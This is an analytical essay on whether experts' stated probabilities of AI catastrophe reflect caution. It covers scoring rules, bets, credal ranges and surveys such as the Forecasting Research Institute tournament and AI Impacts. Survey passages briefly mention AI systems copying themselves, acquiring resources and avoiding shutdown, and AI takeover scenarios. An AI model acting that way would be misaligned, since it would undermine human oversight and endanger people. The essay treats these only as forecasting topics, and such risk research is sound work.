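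In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed participants an unambiguous picture of an event's probability and varied how bad the event would be. Participants judged an event that people could control to be more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. The picture showed the same probability in both cases, so different evidence cannot explain the gap.

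Harris and colleagues explain the result by noting that if a person can still prevent a disaster, underestimating its probability may mean failing to act, while overestimating it may mean only some wasted effort. They conclude that people shift their estimates because of what the estimates are for, and that how bad an outcome is does not inherently bias them.

This is the best support in these studies for caution in a stated probability, specifically caution that depends on how bad the errors would be. It does not involve a credal range, because participants could work out one correct probability from the picture. Those who stated a higher one were departing from the evidence, rather than choosing among several probabilities it allowed. Ambiguity might enlarge the effect, since a person with a range can move a long way without contradicting the evidence.

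The condition that people can control the event also implies that, among people with the same evidence about AI, those who think a warning could still prevent a catastrophe would have more reason to state a high probability than those who think no one can change the outcome. A simple survey could not test this, because people who think a catastrophe is preventable may also expect someone to prevent it, and so sincerely believe it is less likely. A researcher would have to describe the same event with the same chance of prevention to everyone, and vary only whether the answer could influence decision-makers.

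## What bets and scoring rules reveal about imprecise beliefs

Economists often elicit honest probabilities by paying people according to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a person with one precise credence maximizes their expected payment by stating that credence. For people who hold a range of credences, however, the difference between paid and unpaid answers is a poor measure of caution. Their paid answers can also reflect caution, because the scoring rule gives them a new reason to be cautious.

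### The Brier score and the pull of 50%

The most popular rule is the quadratic or Brier score, which dates from 1950. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, use a version in which a forecaster who reports a probability *r* scores 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the event's probability is *p*, the expected score is

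1 − r² − p(1 − 2r)

This is highest when *r* equals *p*. Any other report costs (r − p)² on average.

That cost is small unless the report is far from the speaker's credence. In an earlier example, a speaker with a credence of 15.5% reported 27.1% because understating the danger seemed nine times as bad as overstating it. If a perfect score earned $100, this speaker would lose about $1.35 on average. Anyone who thinks the higher number might help prevent a catastrophe would accept that loss. Payment therefore removes this kind of caution only if the sum is large or the answer stays private.

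Under maxmin, a forecaster with a credal range from *l* to *h* judges each report by its lowest expected score across the range. For reports below 50%, the term 1 − 2r is positive, so a higher *p* lowers the expected score and the worst case is *h*. If *h* is below 50%, the best report is *h*. For reports above 50%, the worst case is *l*, and if *l* is above 50%, the best report is *l*. If the range includes 50%, a report of exactly 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens, and every other report has a lower worst-case score.

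A maxmin forecaster therefore reports the point of the range nearest 50%. If the range is 1% to 20%, the forecaster reports 20%, which has an expected score of at least 0.84, whereas a report of 1% could have an expected score as low as 0.80. The forecaster reports 60% if the range is 60% to 95%, and 50% if it is Wiblin's and Leike's range of 10% to 90%. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) give the general result in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* and credit it to Grünwald and Dawid. The forecaster reports whichever probability in the set gives an honest forecaster the lowest expected score. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 50%.

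For a catastrophe, this looks like pessimism when the range lies below 50% and like optimism when it lies above. But the forecaster worries only about a low score, so how bad the event is doesn't affect the answer. Someone who finds 1% to 20% credible for an AI system curing a disease would also report 20%. Someone pessimistic about outcomes would report 20% for the catastrophe and 1% for the cure.

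Paying people for accuracy can replace caution about the catastrophe with caution about the score. If someone follows the maxmin rule and their whole range of probabilities is below 50%, both kinds of caution lead them to report the high end of the range. So if a study paid AI researchers for accuracy and their numbers stayed the same, the unpaid numbers could still have contained caution.

Forecasters with a precise credence may also report probabilities closer to 50% if they dislike financial risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer.

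In theory, researchers can correct for risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. An expected-utility maximiser then reports honestly, however much they dislike financial risk. A maxmin forecaster still reports the point in their range nearest 50%, because paying in lottery tickets doesn't change the worst case. Chambers and colleagues add that lottery payments can perform worse in practice than ordinary scoring rules.

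### Matching probabilities on both sides of a bet

Bets can reveal a range of probabilities that a single scored report doesn't show. Suppose someone who follows the maxmin rule finds probabilities from 1% to 20% credible for an AI catastrophe that would leave people alive to collect their winnings. A researcher offers this person a prize if the catastrophe happens, then asks what known chance of the same prize would be equally good. The answer is the person's matching probability. For this bet, the worst case is a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the person answers 1%.

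The researcher then offers the prize if the catastrophe does not happen. The chance of winning is now between 80% and 99%, and the person's matching probability is 80%. The two answers add up to 81%, and the 19-point shortfall from 100% equals the width of the range. A person with one precise credence would give answers that add up to 100%.

The prices in the earlier blackout example fell short in the same way. But matching probabilities are easier to interpret than prices, because the value of the prize cancels out, as does any distortion that affects known and unknown chances alike.

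For an alpha-maxmin follower, the matching probability is αl + (1 − α)h for the bet on the event and α(1 − h) + (1 − α)(1 − l) for the bet against it. Their sum is

1 + (1 − 2α)(h − l)

| Alpha | Bet on the catastrophe | Bet against it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 5.75% | 84.75% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 20% | 99% | 119% |

A sum below 100% indicates aversion to ambiguity, and a sum above 100% indicates a taste for it. A sum of 100% is harder to interpret, because it could come from a precise credence or from an alpha of one half with a range of any width. In the experiments described earlier, typical alphas were only slightly above one half. At an alpha of 0.55, the range of 1% to 20% gives a sum of about 98%, and careless answers could easily hide a gap of two points.

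### Why the check misses caution about outcomes

Researchers might try the same check without bets by asking for the probability of a catastrophe and then the probability of no catastrophe. This would not detect the hypothesized caution in people's p(doom) estimates.

Suppose someone finds any probability of catastrophe from 1% to 20% credible and answers from the pessimistic end because a catastrophe would be terrible. This person gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding one. The answers add up to 100%, as they would for someone with a precise credence of 20%, because catastrophe is the bad outcome in both questions and the person uses the same end of the range each time. With bets, the pessimistic end changes when the prize moves from one outcome to the other.

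If plain answers did fall short of 100%, the person would more likely be describing the strength of the evidence on each side, as in Lohn's triplets.

Researchers can still use bets to help detect caution by comparing them with a plain statement about the same event. For a maxmin follower, the bet on the catastrophe gives the low end of the range, and the bet against it gives the high end (100% − 80% = 20%). A plain answer of 18% would then be close to the pessimistic end. For other alphas, the bets give two points inside the range, so the comparison is less exact.

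### Corrections to scored reports

Researchers can also correct distortions in scored reports after people make them. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) developed such a correction in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*. A participant first makes scored reports about events with known probabilities, in steps of 5 percentage points. If the participant reports 35% when the known probability is 30%, the researcher later treats a report of 35% about the weather as a belief of 30%.

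This corrects for attitudes to risk, but not for attitudes to ambiguity. Someone who follows maxmin and has a range of 1% to 20% might report known probabilities perfectly. The correction would then leave their report of 20% unchanged, and the researcher would record a belief of 20%.

Kothiyal and colleagues identify two further problems with the ordinary Brier score. One is that people with different beliefs can all report exactly 50%, so that report can't be traced to a single belief. In one of their examples, everyone whose probability is between about 43% and 57% reports 50%. They note that studies often find many reports at exactly 50%, although few reports in Offerman and colleagues' experiment seem to have been affected.

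The other problem is that a forecaster who reports a probability below 50% always scores lower if the event happens than if it doesn't. The researcher therefore learns how much weight the forecaster gives the event when it lowers their score, but not how much they would give it if it raised their score.

They solve both problems by adding a constant to one of the payments. If the forecaster gets an extra point when the event happens, the score is higher when it happens than when it doesn't, whatever the forecaster reports (except at 0%, where the two scores are equal). A maxmin follower then always treats the low end of the range as the worst case and reports it. If the extra point comes when the event does not happen, the same person reports the high end.

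| Credal range | Ordinary Brier score | Extra point if the event happens | Extra point if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 10% to 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% to 95% | 60% | 60% | 95% |

A person with one precise credence who maximises their expected score would give the same report in all three versions, because they cannot influence who gets the extra point. Using both bonuses therefore shows whether a maxmin follower has a range and where it ends. Chambers and colleagues make the general point that varying the rule can reveal the whole set of probabilities.

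With alpha-maxmin, Ana and Ben would again give matching reports under either bonus, because their different ranges and alphas produce the same decision weights. Kothiyal and colleagues offer no way to separate range from alpha, and say that decision theorists have not agreed on how far ambiguity concerns belief and how far it concerns attitude. They did not test their method in an experiment.

Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows how large the distortion can be even for someone with a precise credence. Even if the researcher has adjusted the payments for how the person values money, someone who distorts probabilities as in prospect theory reports decision weights instead of their credence. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a person whose credence is 20% reports 39.3% if all the scores are gains and 25.7% if they are all losses.

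To recover the 20%, Carvalho would first measure how the person distorts known probabilities and then reverse the distortion. But the result depends on using the right theory of how people choose. Under another theory he considers, the same person would report 43.1%, and a researcher who applied the prospect-theory correction to that number would get the wrong credence. Carvalho's method also assumes there is a single credence to recover.

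### Bets that people can split

Schmidt's mixing bets measure the range by letting people hedge. A participant divides lottery tickets between an event and its opposite, at odds the researcher sets. Suppose putting every ticket on a catastrophe gives a 90% chance of a prize if it happens, and putting every ticket on the opposite gives a 10% chance if it doesn't. Putting a tenth of the tickets on the catastrophe and the rest on the opposite then gives a 9% chance whether or not the catastrophe happens.

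A maxmin follower with a range of 1% to 20% compares the worst case of each choice. Betting everything on the catastrophe could give as little as a 0.9% chance of the prize (90% of 1%), and betting everything against it could give as little as 8% (10% of 80%). The split guarantees a 9% chance, so the participant chooses it. Someone with a precise credence never needs to split, because all three choices are equally good at a credence of 10%, and one of the two undivided bets is better at any other credence.

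The odds in this example correspond to a probability of 10%, the only credence at which the two undivided bets are equally good. The researcher repeats the task at other odds, and the maxmin follower splits the tickets whenever the corresponding probability lies between 1% and 20%. The researcher pays out only one randomly chosen round, to discourage participants from using one round to hedge another.

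Schmidt tried a simple version on 43 people, who could win €10. An urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were blue and an unknown number, from 0 to 60, had dots. About 45% of participants split their bets on the dotted balls at two or more odds, which is the sign of ambiguity. About 15% did the same for the blue balls, although they knew the chance of drawing one, so some of the splitting on the dotted balls may also have come from confusion or habit rather than ambiguity.

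In a later experiment, *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (Schmidt 2019) found almost as much ambiguity about a stock index, and about whether another participant would cooperate in a game, as about an Ellsberg urn. This supports the idea that people have ranges for events outside the laboratory. But only a small share of participants split their tickets as sharply as maxmin predicts. Most hedged more moderately, which fits milder theories of ambiguity aversion. Under those theories, the odds at which a person splits show only part of the range, so the method gives a minimum width. The basic version also can't measure the range of someone who likes ambiguity, so Schmidt proposes a version with two separate choices for them.

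### Scoring a stated range

A researcher could instead ask for the range itself and score that. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved that no ordinary scoring rule gives people an incentive to report their true range. By their definition, such a rule must score the true range at least as well, on average, as any other answer under every probability in the range, and better under at least one.

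Suppose a scoring rule is meant to encourage honest answers from both Ines, who has a precise credence of 10%, and Omar, who has a range of 1% to 20%. If the probability is 10%, the answer "10%" must have at least as high an expected score as "1% to 20%", or Ines would do better by pretending to be vague. But "1% to 20%" must also have at least as high an expected score as "10%" under every probability in Omar's range, which includes 10%. The two answers must therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 10%. Extending this argument to every number and every range leaves only rules that give every answer the same score, so nobody has a reason to be honest.

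Singh and colleagues cite three earlier papers with similar results. They summarize one, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, as warning that compromises between the requirements can reward false precision. A competition that scored AI forecasters on their ranges could therefore lead them to state ranges narrower than their actual beliefs.

Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a minister pays Omar, the forecaster, a share of the benefit from the minister's decision. If the minister announces in advance that the decision will depend only on the high end, Omar earns as much by saying "20%" as by giving his whole range. So the minister promises to choose the weight on each end at random after hearing the forecast, and tells Omar only how likely each weight is. Both ends can then affect his payment. Singh and colleagues prove that Omar's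 best answer is then his true range, provided the minister always has a single best action.

The proof also requires the forecaster to judge the payment using the minister's weights. If Omar is committed to maxmin, he may keep using that rule instead. Suppose his payment is a Brier score on the number that the random weights produce from the two ends of his stated range. Omar would want that number to be 20% every time, so he would state a range of 20% to 20%. The method suits a forecaster who has a range and no settled attitude towards it, but it does not remove an existing attitude.

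### Bets on extinction

Schmidt suggests mixing bets for single events such as a job loss, a bank default or a nuclear war. Winnings would be hard to collect after a nuclear war, and nobody could collect them after human extinction.

A prize paid only if extinction happens is worthless even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming, because nobody would be left to use it. If all bets and lotteries pay out at the end of the period, the matching probability for a bet on extinction is therefore 0%. For a bet against extinction it is 100%, because the lottery prize is also useful only to survivors. The two add up to 100%, so the person looks like someone with a precise credence of zero in extinction.

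Scoring rules fail for the same reason. A forecaster who cares only about the score can ignore the futures in which everyone dies. In the others, reporting a probability r earns a Brier score of 1 − r², which is highest when r is 0%. Rewarding forecasters with reputation instead of money does not help, since nobody would survive to see that a report of 0% was wrong.

One substitute is to pay the worried person first. A sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. Leaving interest aside, someone with a precise credence of 20% in extinction breaks even by promising $125, because they have an 80% chance of having to repay. But a maxmin follower with a range of 1% to 20% would promise only about $101, since the worst case for a borrower is that survival is 99% likely. As the lender, the same person would demand $125. The repayment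 they accept therefore reflects the low end of their range when they borrow and the high end when they lend.

Interest makes such loans hard to interpret. At 4% a year, $100 grows to about $148 in ten years, so a small disagreement about interest could hide a 1% risk of extinction. The sceptic may also doubt that the borrower will repay.

Bets on smaller or earlier events, such as a blackout caused by an AI system, can pay the winner. They can show how a person treats ambiguity about AI, but they do not show the range of probabilities the person gives to extinction.

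Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes a way to score answers without knowing the outcome. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. Answers score highly if they are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of AI researchers put p(doom) above 10% and the group had predicted that 25% would, that answer would score well. Prelec shows that truthful answers have the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority.

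This could discourage researchers from hiding an unpopular view. It would do less to remove caution, because it compares each answer only with other people's answers. It also doesn't settle which number is truthful for someone whose belief is a range. If most respondents take p(doom) to mean the high end of their range, they can all sincerely report that number.

A thought experiment replaces the prize with humanity's survival. A genie offers to decide humanity's fate by spinning a wheel that has a known chance of catastrophe and otherwise guarantees a good future. The person states the highest chance of catastrophe at which they would still let the genie spin it. If they have one precise credence in catastrophe and maximise expected utility, their answer equals that credence. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and whose credences range from 1% to 20% judges the present course by its worst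 case, so they accept any wheel with less than a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The wheel therefore measures the decision weight on catastrophe, including any caution. Researchers could compare that weight with the p(doom) the same person states. Someone who says 10% but would accept a wheel with an 18% chance of catastrophe seems to keep at least some caution out of the stated number. If both answers are 18%, the person may have a precise credence of 18% or may have included the same caution in both answers.

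## What AI risk surveys and public statements show

Since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of people how likely an AI catastrophe is, usually allowing only a single number as the answer. These surveys show what besides caution can change a stated probability, and by how much, but nobody designed them to test whether caution affects the answers.

### A tournament and a change of format

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were specialists in each threat and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement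 on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

The specialists' figure for AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio for nuclear war is similar. Specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, according to figures in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap between the two groups may therefore not be specific to AI. Specialists might lean towards the high end of their range because they would feel responsible for a disaster they had played down. But people who already think a danger is serious may also be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would produce the same gap without any caution.

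Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological threats and nuclear war. Someone who always leans towards the bad end of a range would do this, and so would someone who thinks civilisation is fragile.

Changing the question's format had a far larger effect. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The institute later showed people from the same sample ten examples of known chances, such as 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

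Extinction is equally bad whether people answer in percentages or odds, so concern about the stakes cannot explain the drop. The drop is also larger than the thirtyfold difference between the ends of a 1% to 30% range. However, the institute also gave people answering in odds examples of rare events, which may have lowered the answers by themselves. Commenters on the announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving some people rare examples as percentages and others everyday examples as odds.

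An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most specialists had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold, as one commenter imagined, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

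### A 250-fold gap

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 researchers who were concerned about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly and gave them eight weeks to work out why. (These are the two groups whose estimates Lohn reinterpreted.)

The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Between the start and the end of the study, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

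Each participant answered this question with a single number. The ranges that Rosenberg and colleagues publish, such as 4% to 65% for the concerned group at the start, show how much participants differed from one another, but not whether a participant who said 25% would also have found 5% or 50% credible.

Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

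The two groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms.

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 0.1% | 250 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of six very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of six very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

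The six outcomes are three routes to extinction, the loss of half the population, and two ways in which AI could make most people's lives miserable. The sceptics' 30% would be surprising if they avoided high numbers in general. The figure fits better with a disagreement about how soon AI will become dangerous and how hard it is to kill everybody. Caution could still have influenced their answers, because a 30% chance spread over a thousand years is less likely to cause panic than a 30% chance this century.

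The participants also divided 100% among possible outcomes for 2100, including good ones. The concerned group gave a median of 38% to a future with powerful AI and very high well-being, while the sceptics gave it 13.5%. People who lean towards the bad end of every range would be expected to give good outcomes low probabilities. The concerned group seems to expect AI to change the world more, for better or worse. But the groups were small, and 38% lay within the middle half of the sceptics' answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

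Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader habits of thought. As one example, a concerned participant whom they call Teshi said that sceptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. If each side lists six steps and gives each a 50% chance, the sceptics get a 1.6% chance of extinction and the concerned people get 98.4%.

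A gap that large can therefore appear without any caution, though caution could still influence which outcome a person treats as the default. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim. One way to choose the default is to put the onus on whoever predicts something radical, as Ord described.

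### Why participants changed their numbers

One sceptic's explanation comes close to the hypothesis. This person had entered 0.2%, then worked through a series of questions from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and got a result about a hundred times lower. The sceptic admitted to "hedging up", partly because the event was "too far away in time to have any idea what will happen" and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. They then lowered the forecast only to 0.1%, still about 50 times the calculated figure.

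Hedging upwards raises a small probability, as caution would. But the sceptic hedges because they know too little and because of how the number would look, not because of the harm an error could do. This is more like the drift towards 50% in the dementia survey than like raising an estimate for fear of leaving people unprepared.

Other participants described different influences on their forecasts. One sceptic doubled theirs because most people's were higher. Another reported "endlessly arguing with myself" over how many zeros to put after the decimal point, and raised their forecast tenfold "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

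Several sceptics kept the stakes separate from the probability, as Jeffrey recommended. They stated low probabilities and used the stakes to argue for action. One considered the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts during the project. Three of them cited the attention AI had started to get from governments and the public, explaining that they expected regulation to reduce the danger. That explanation is consistent with sincere forecasts, but someone who had been reporting the high end of a range as a warning would also have less reason to do so once people were listening.

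### Surveys from 2023 to 2026

The most often quoted survey dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One of several versions of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was again 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean as 14.4%.

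Another version asked about the long-run outcome if AI became able to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites figures from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording, for the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The wordings differed in the period, the conditions and the event, so comparing the answers cannot isolate the effect of the stakes.

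The mean was about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. These people may be more cautious than their colleagues, or they may believe the danger is greater. Researchers also differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this survey as evidence that differences in exposure explain part of the disagreement. A researcher would need to know that two people had seen the same evidence before comparing their numbers to detect caution.

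In March 2026, people attending an event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered a version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. Afterwards, the median was 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question concerned "unimpeded" AI development, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers think. The event could also have changed both what people believed and how strongly they felt about the stakes.

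The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast they were asked to assume AI would advance before 2030.

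| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This comparison changes the circumstances and keeps the harm the same, whereas a test for caution would do the reverse. It does show that experts change their estimates when a fact relevant to the risk changes.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than specialists did. A general habit of playing down AI's dangers would not explain why superforecasters now consider the smaller disaster more likely than experts do.

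Two other sources give low figures for the largest disasters. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

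### What a public range means

Most public figures give a probability of AI catastrophe with little explanation, and their estimates often assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts statements from two AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

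Some speakers have explained their figures in more detail, and they rarely mention caution. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but that he would say 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account. For example, if his own figure was 50% and the people he respects averaged 5%, giving his own view 22% of the weight would produce about 15%.

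Hinton defers to other informed people by treating their opinions as evidence, which lowers his estimate. Fear of understating the danger would have pulled him towards the higher number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only his 10% to 20% estimate, so its readers cannot see that he adjusted his first impression. In a recent BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

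AI researcher Yoshua Bengio derived his figure of about 20% for AI catastrophe from several estimates. They included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so either another estimate or a final adjustment lowered the figure.

A published range may not show which probabilities a person finds credible. Lists of p(doom) estimates show Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at 10% to 90%. In the 2022 essay behind this entry, he imagined that transformative AI would arrive very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case below 10% or above 90%. He was rejecting other people's confidence rather than giving his own range. *The AI Risk Spectrum*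 has him at 50%, the midpoint of that band. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's range of 5% to 50%, from October 2026, covers different definitions of doom.

Ord is one of the few speakers who have given both a credal range and a single number for the same event. If his range runs from 3.3% to 30%, which comes from dividing and multiplying 10% by three, his 10% is exactly in the middle in terms of ratios. It looks optimistic only in percentage points, where it lies a quarter of the way up the range, as it would for someone with an alpha of 0.25.

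Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a less certain example. He has put the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His single number is at the top of his range, as the pessimistic version of the hypothesis predicts. But he gave the answers on different occasions, so his views may have changed, and the two phrases may not describe the same event.

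### Speakers who bring up the stakes

Forecasters can be open about how caution affects their headline numbers. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that forecasts of artificial general intelligence should lead with the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the usual 50%, because the whole world is at stake. Caution leads him to choose an earlier date but does not change his probabilities, and readers can see from the "10%" which point he chose. A p(doom) of 25% has no such label, so readers cannot tell whether it is an average or the top of a range.

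The mathematician Timothy Gowers kept the stakes separate from the probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be and so much was at stake. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

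Gowers also describes a motive that could lower people's numbers. He had avoided thinking about the subject because he was "worried that it would force me to face up to moral responsibilities". If he had concluded that there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have felt obliged to make a big effort to reduce that risk. Someone who finds anything from 2% to 30% credible could settle on 2% to protect their own way of life rather than to spare the public a false alarm.

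### Whether people have a credence to report

The hypothesis assumes that people hold some belief about AI catastrophe, even if it is only a range. Many may hold nothing that definite and make up a number when asked. One commenter on the tournament suggested that some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and give very different numbers depending on the format. On that view, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" can both mean "very unlikely", and neither number is a degree of belief.

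Even people who had studied the subject gave unstable answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how participants would revise their forecasts if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group first spent about ten minutes on the question and treated such events as one of the worst signs. On a second attempt, which took about an hour, the median participant treated them as a good sign and lowered the probability of existential catastrophe to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

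The numbers still seem to reflect some belief. Six of the 22 participants ended the eight weeks with the same forecast they started with, and most of the others changed theirs only a little. Invented numbers would probably vary more, although people can remember and repeat an earlier answer.

Each participant's probabilities were also mostly consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance and says that catastrophe would have a 50% chance if that event happened. These figures imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so giving it a 1% chance overall would be a contradiction. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers for such contradictions and discarded only 13. However, they first let people correct contradictions, so the original answers were less consistent than this suggests.

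These replies support people's comparisons better than their absolute numbers. A forecaster could be confident that rapid AI progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, yet have no idea whether the risks are 10% and 2% or 0.1% and 0.02%. This forecaster has a very wide range of plausible probabilities, as the hypothesis assumes. But the number they state could depend mostly on the format of the question, an answer they remember or other people's forecasts, and very little on caution.

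### Four tests

Four experiments would help to distinguish caution from other explanations for the stated probabilities. Nobody appears to have run any of them on AI questions, although some surveys have collected part of the necessary information.

| Test | What caution about errors predicts | What a rival explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the harm worse and keep the evidence the same | The number changes | No change, if people report a precise credence |
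| Ask for the chance of survival as well | The two answers add up to 100% | A total below 100%, if people report how strong the evidence is |
| Compare wide ranges with narrow ones | The number lies further from the midpoint of a wide range | The distance depends on how far the range is from 50%, if answers drift |
| Change who will see the answer | The number changes with what the audience might do | No change, if people report a precise credence |

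The first test needs one event with two levels of harm, such as the earlier power cut with or without a hospital generator. Harris, Corner and Hahn's experiment shows that the method can work when people see a picture of the probability. Existing AI surveys cannot serve as this test because the smaller and larger disasters in them are different events.

Asking for the chance of survival as well as the chance of catastrophe cannot distinguish caution from a precise credence, but it can show whether people are describing the evidence, as Lohn suspects some do. Researchers should put the two questions to different people, so that nobody subtracts the first answer from 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues' survey of outcomes could not serve as this test because it required participants' answers to add up to 100%. A total below 100% would suggest that people are describing the evidence, but Einhorn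 and Hogarth's model can also produce one. In the earlier example of a person who dwells on lower values, a starting estimate of 10% for catastrophe becomes 21.7% and the matching 90% for survival becomes 73%, for a total of about 95%.

The third test requires a range and a single number from each person. Someone with an alpha of 0.75 would report 7.5% for a range of 5% to 8.33%, only 0.8 points above the midpoint. For a range of 1% to 30%, the same person would report 22.75%, more than seven points above the midpoint. Respondents to the Harvard survey rated their confidence in their estimates, which gives a rough idea of how uncertain they felt but does not show whether each person's number is near the top or the bottom of their range.

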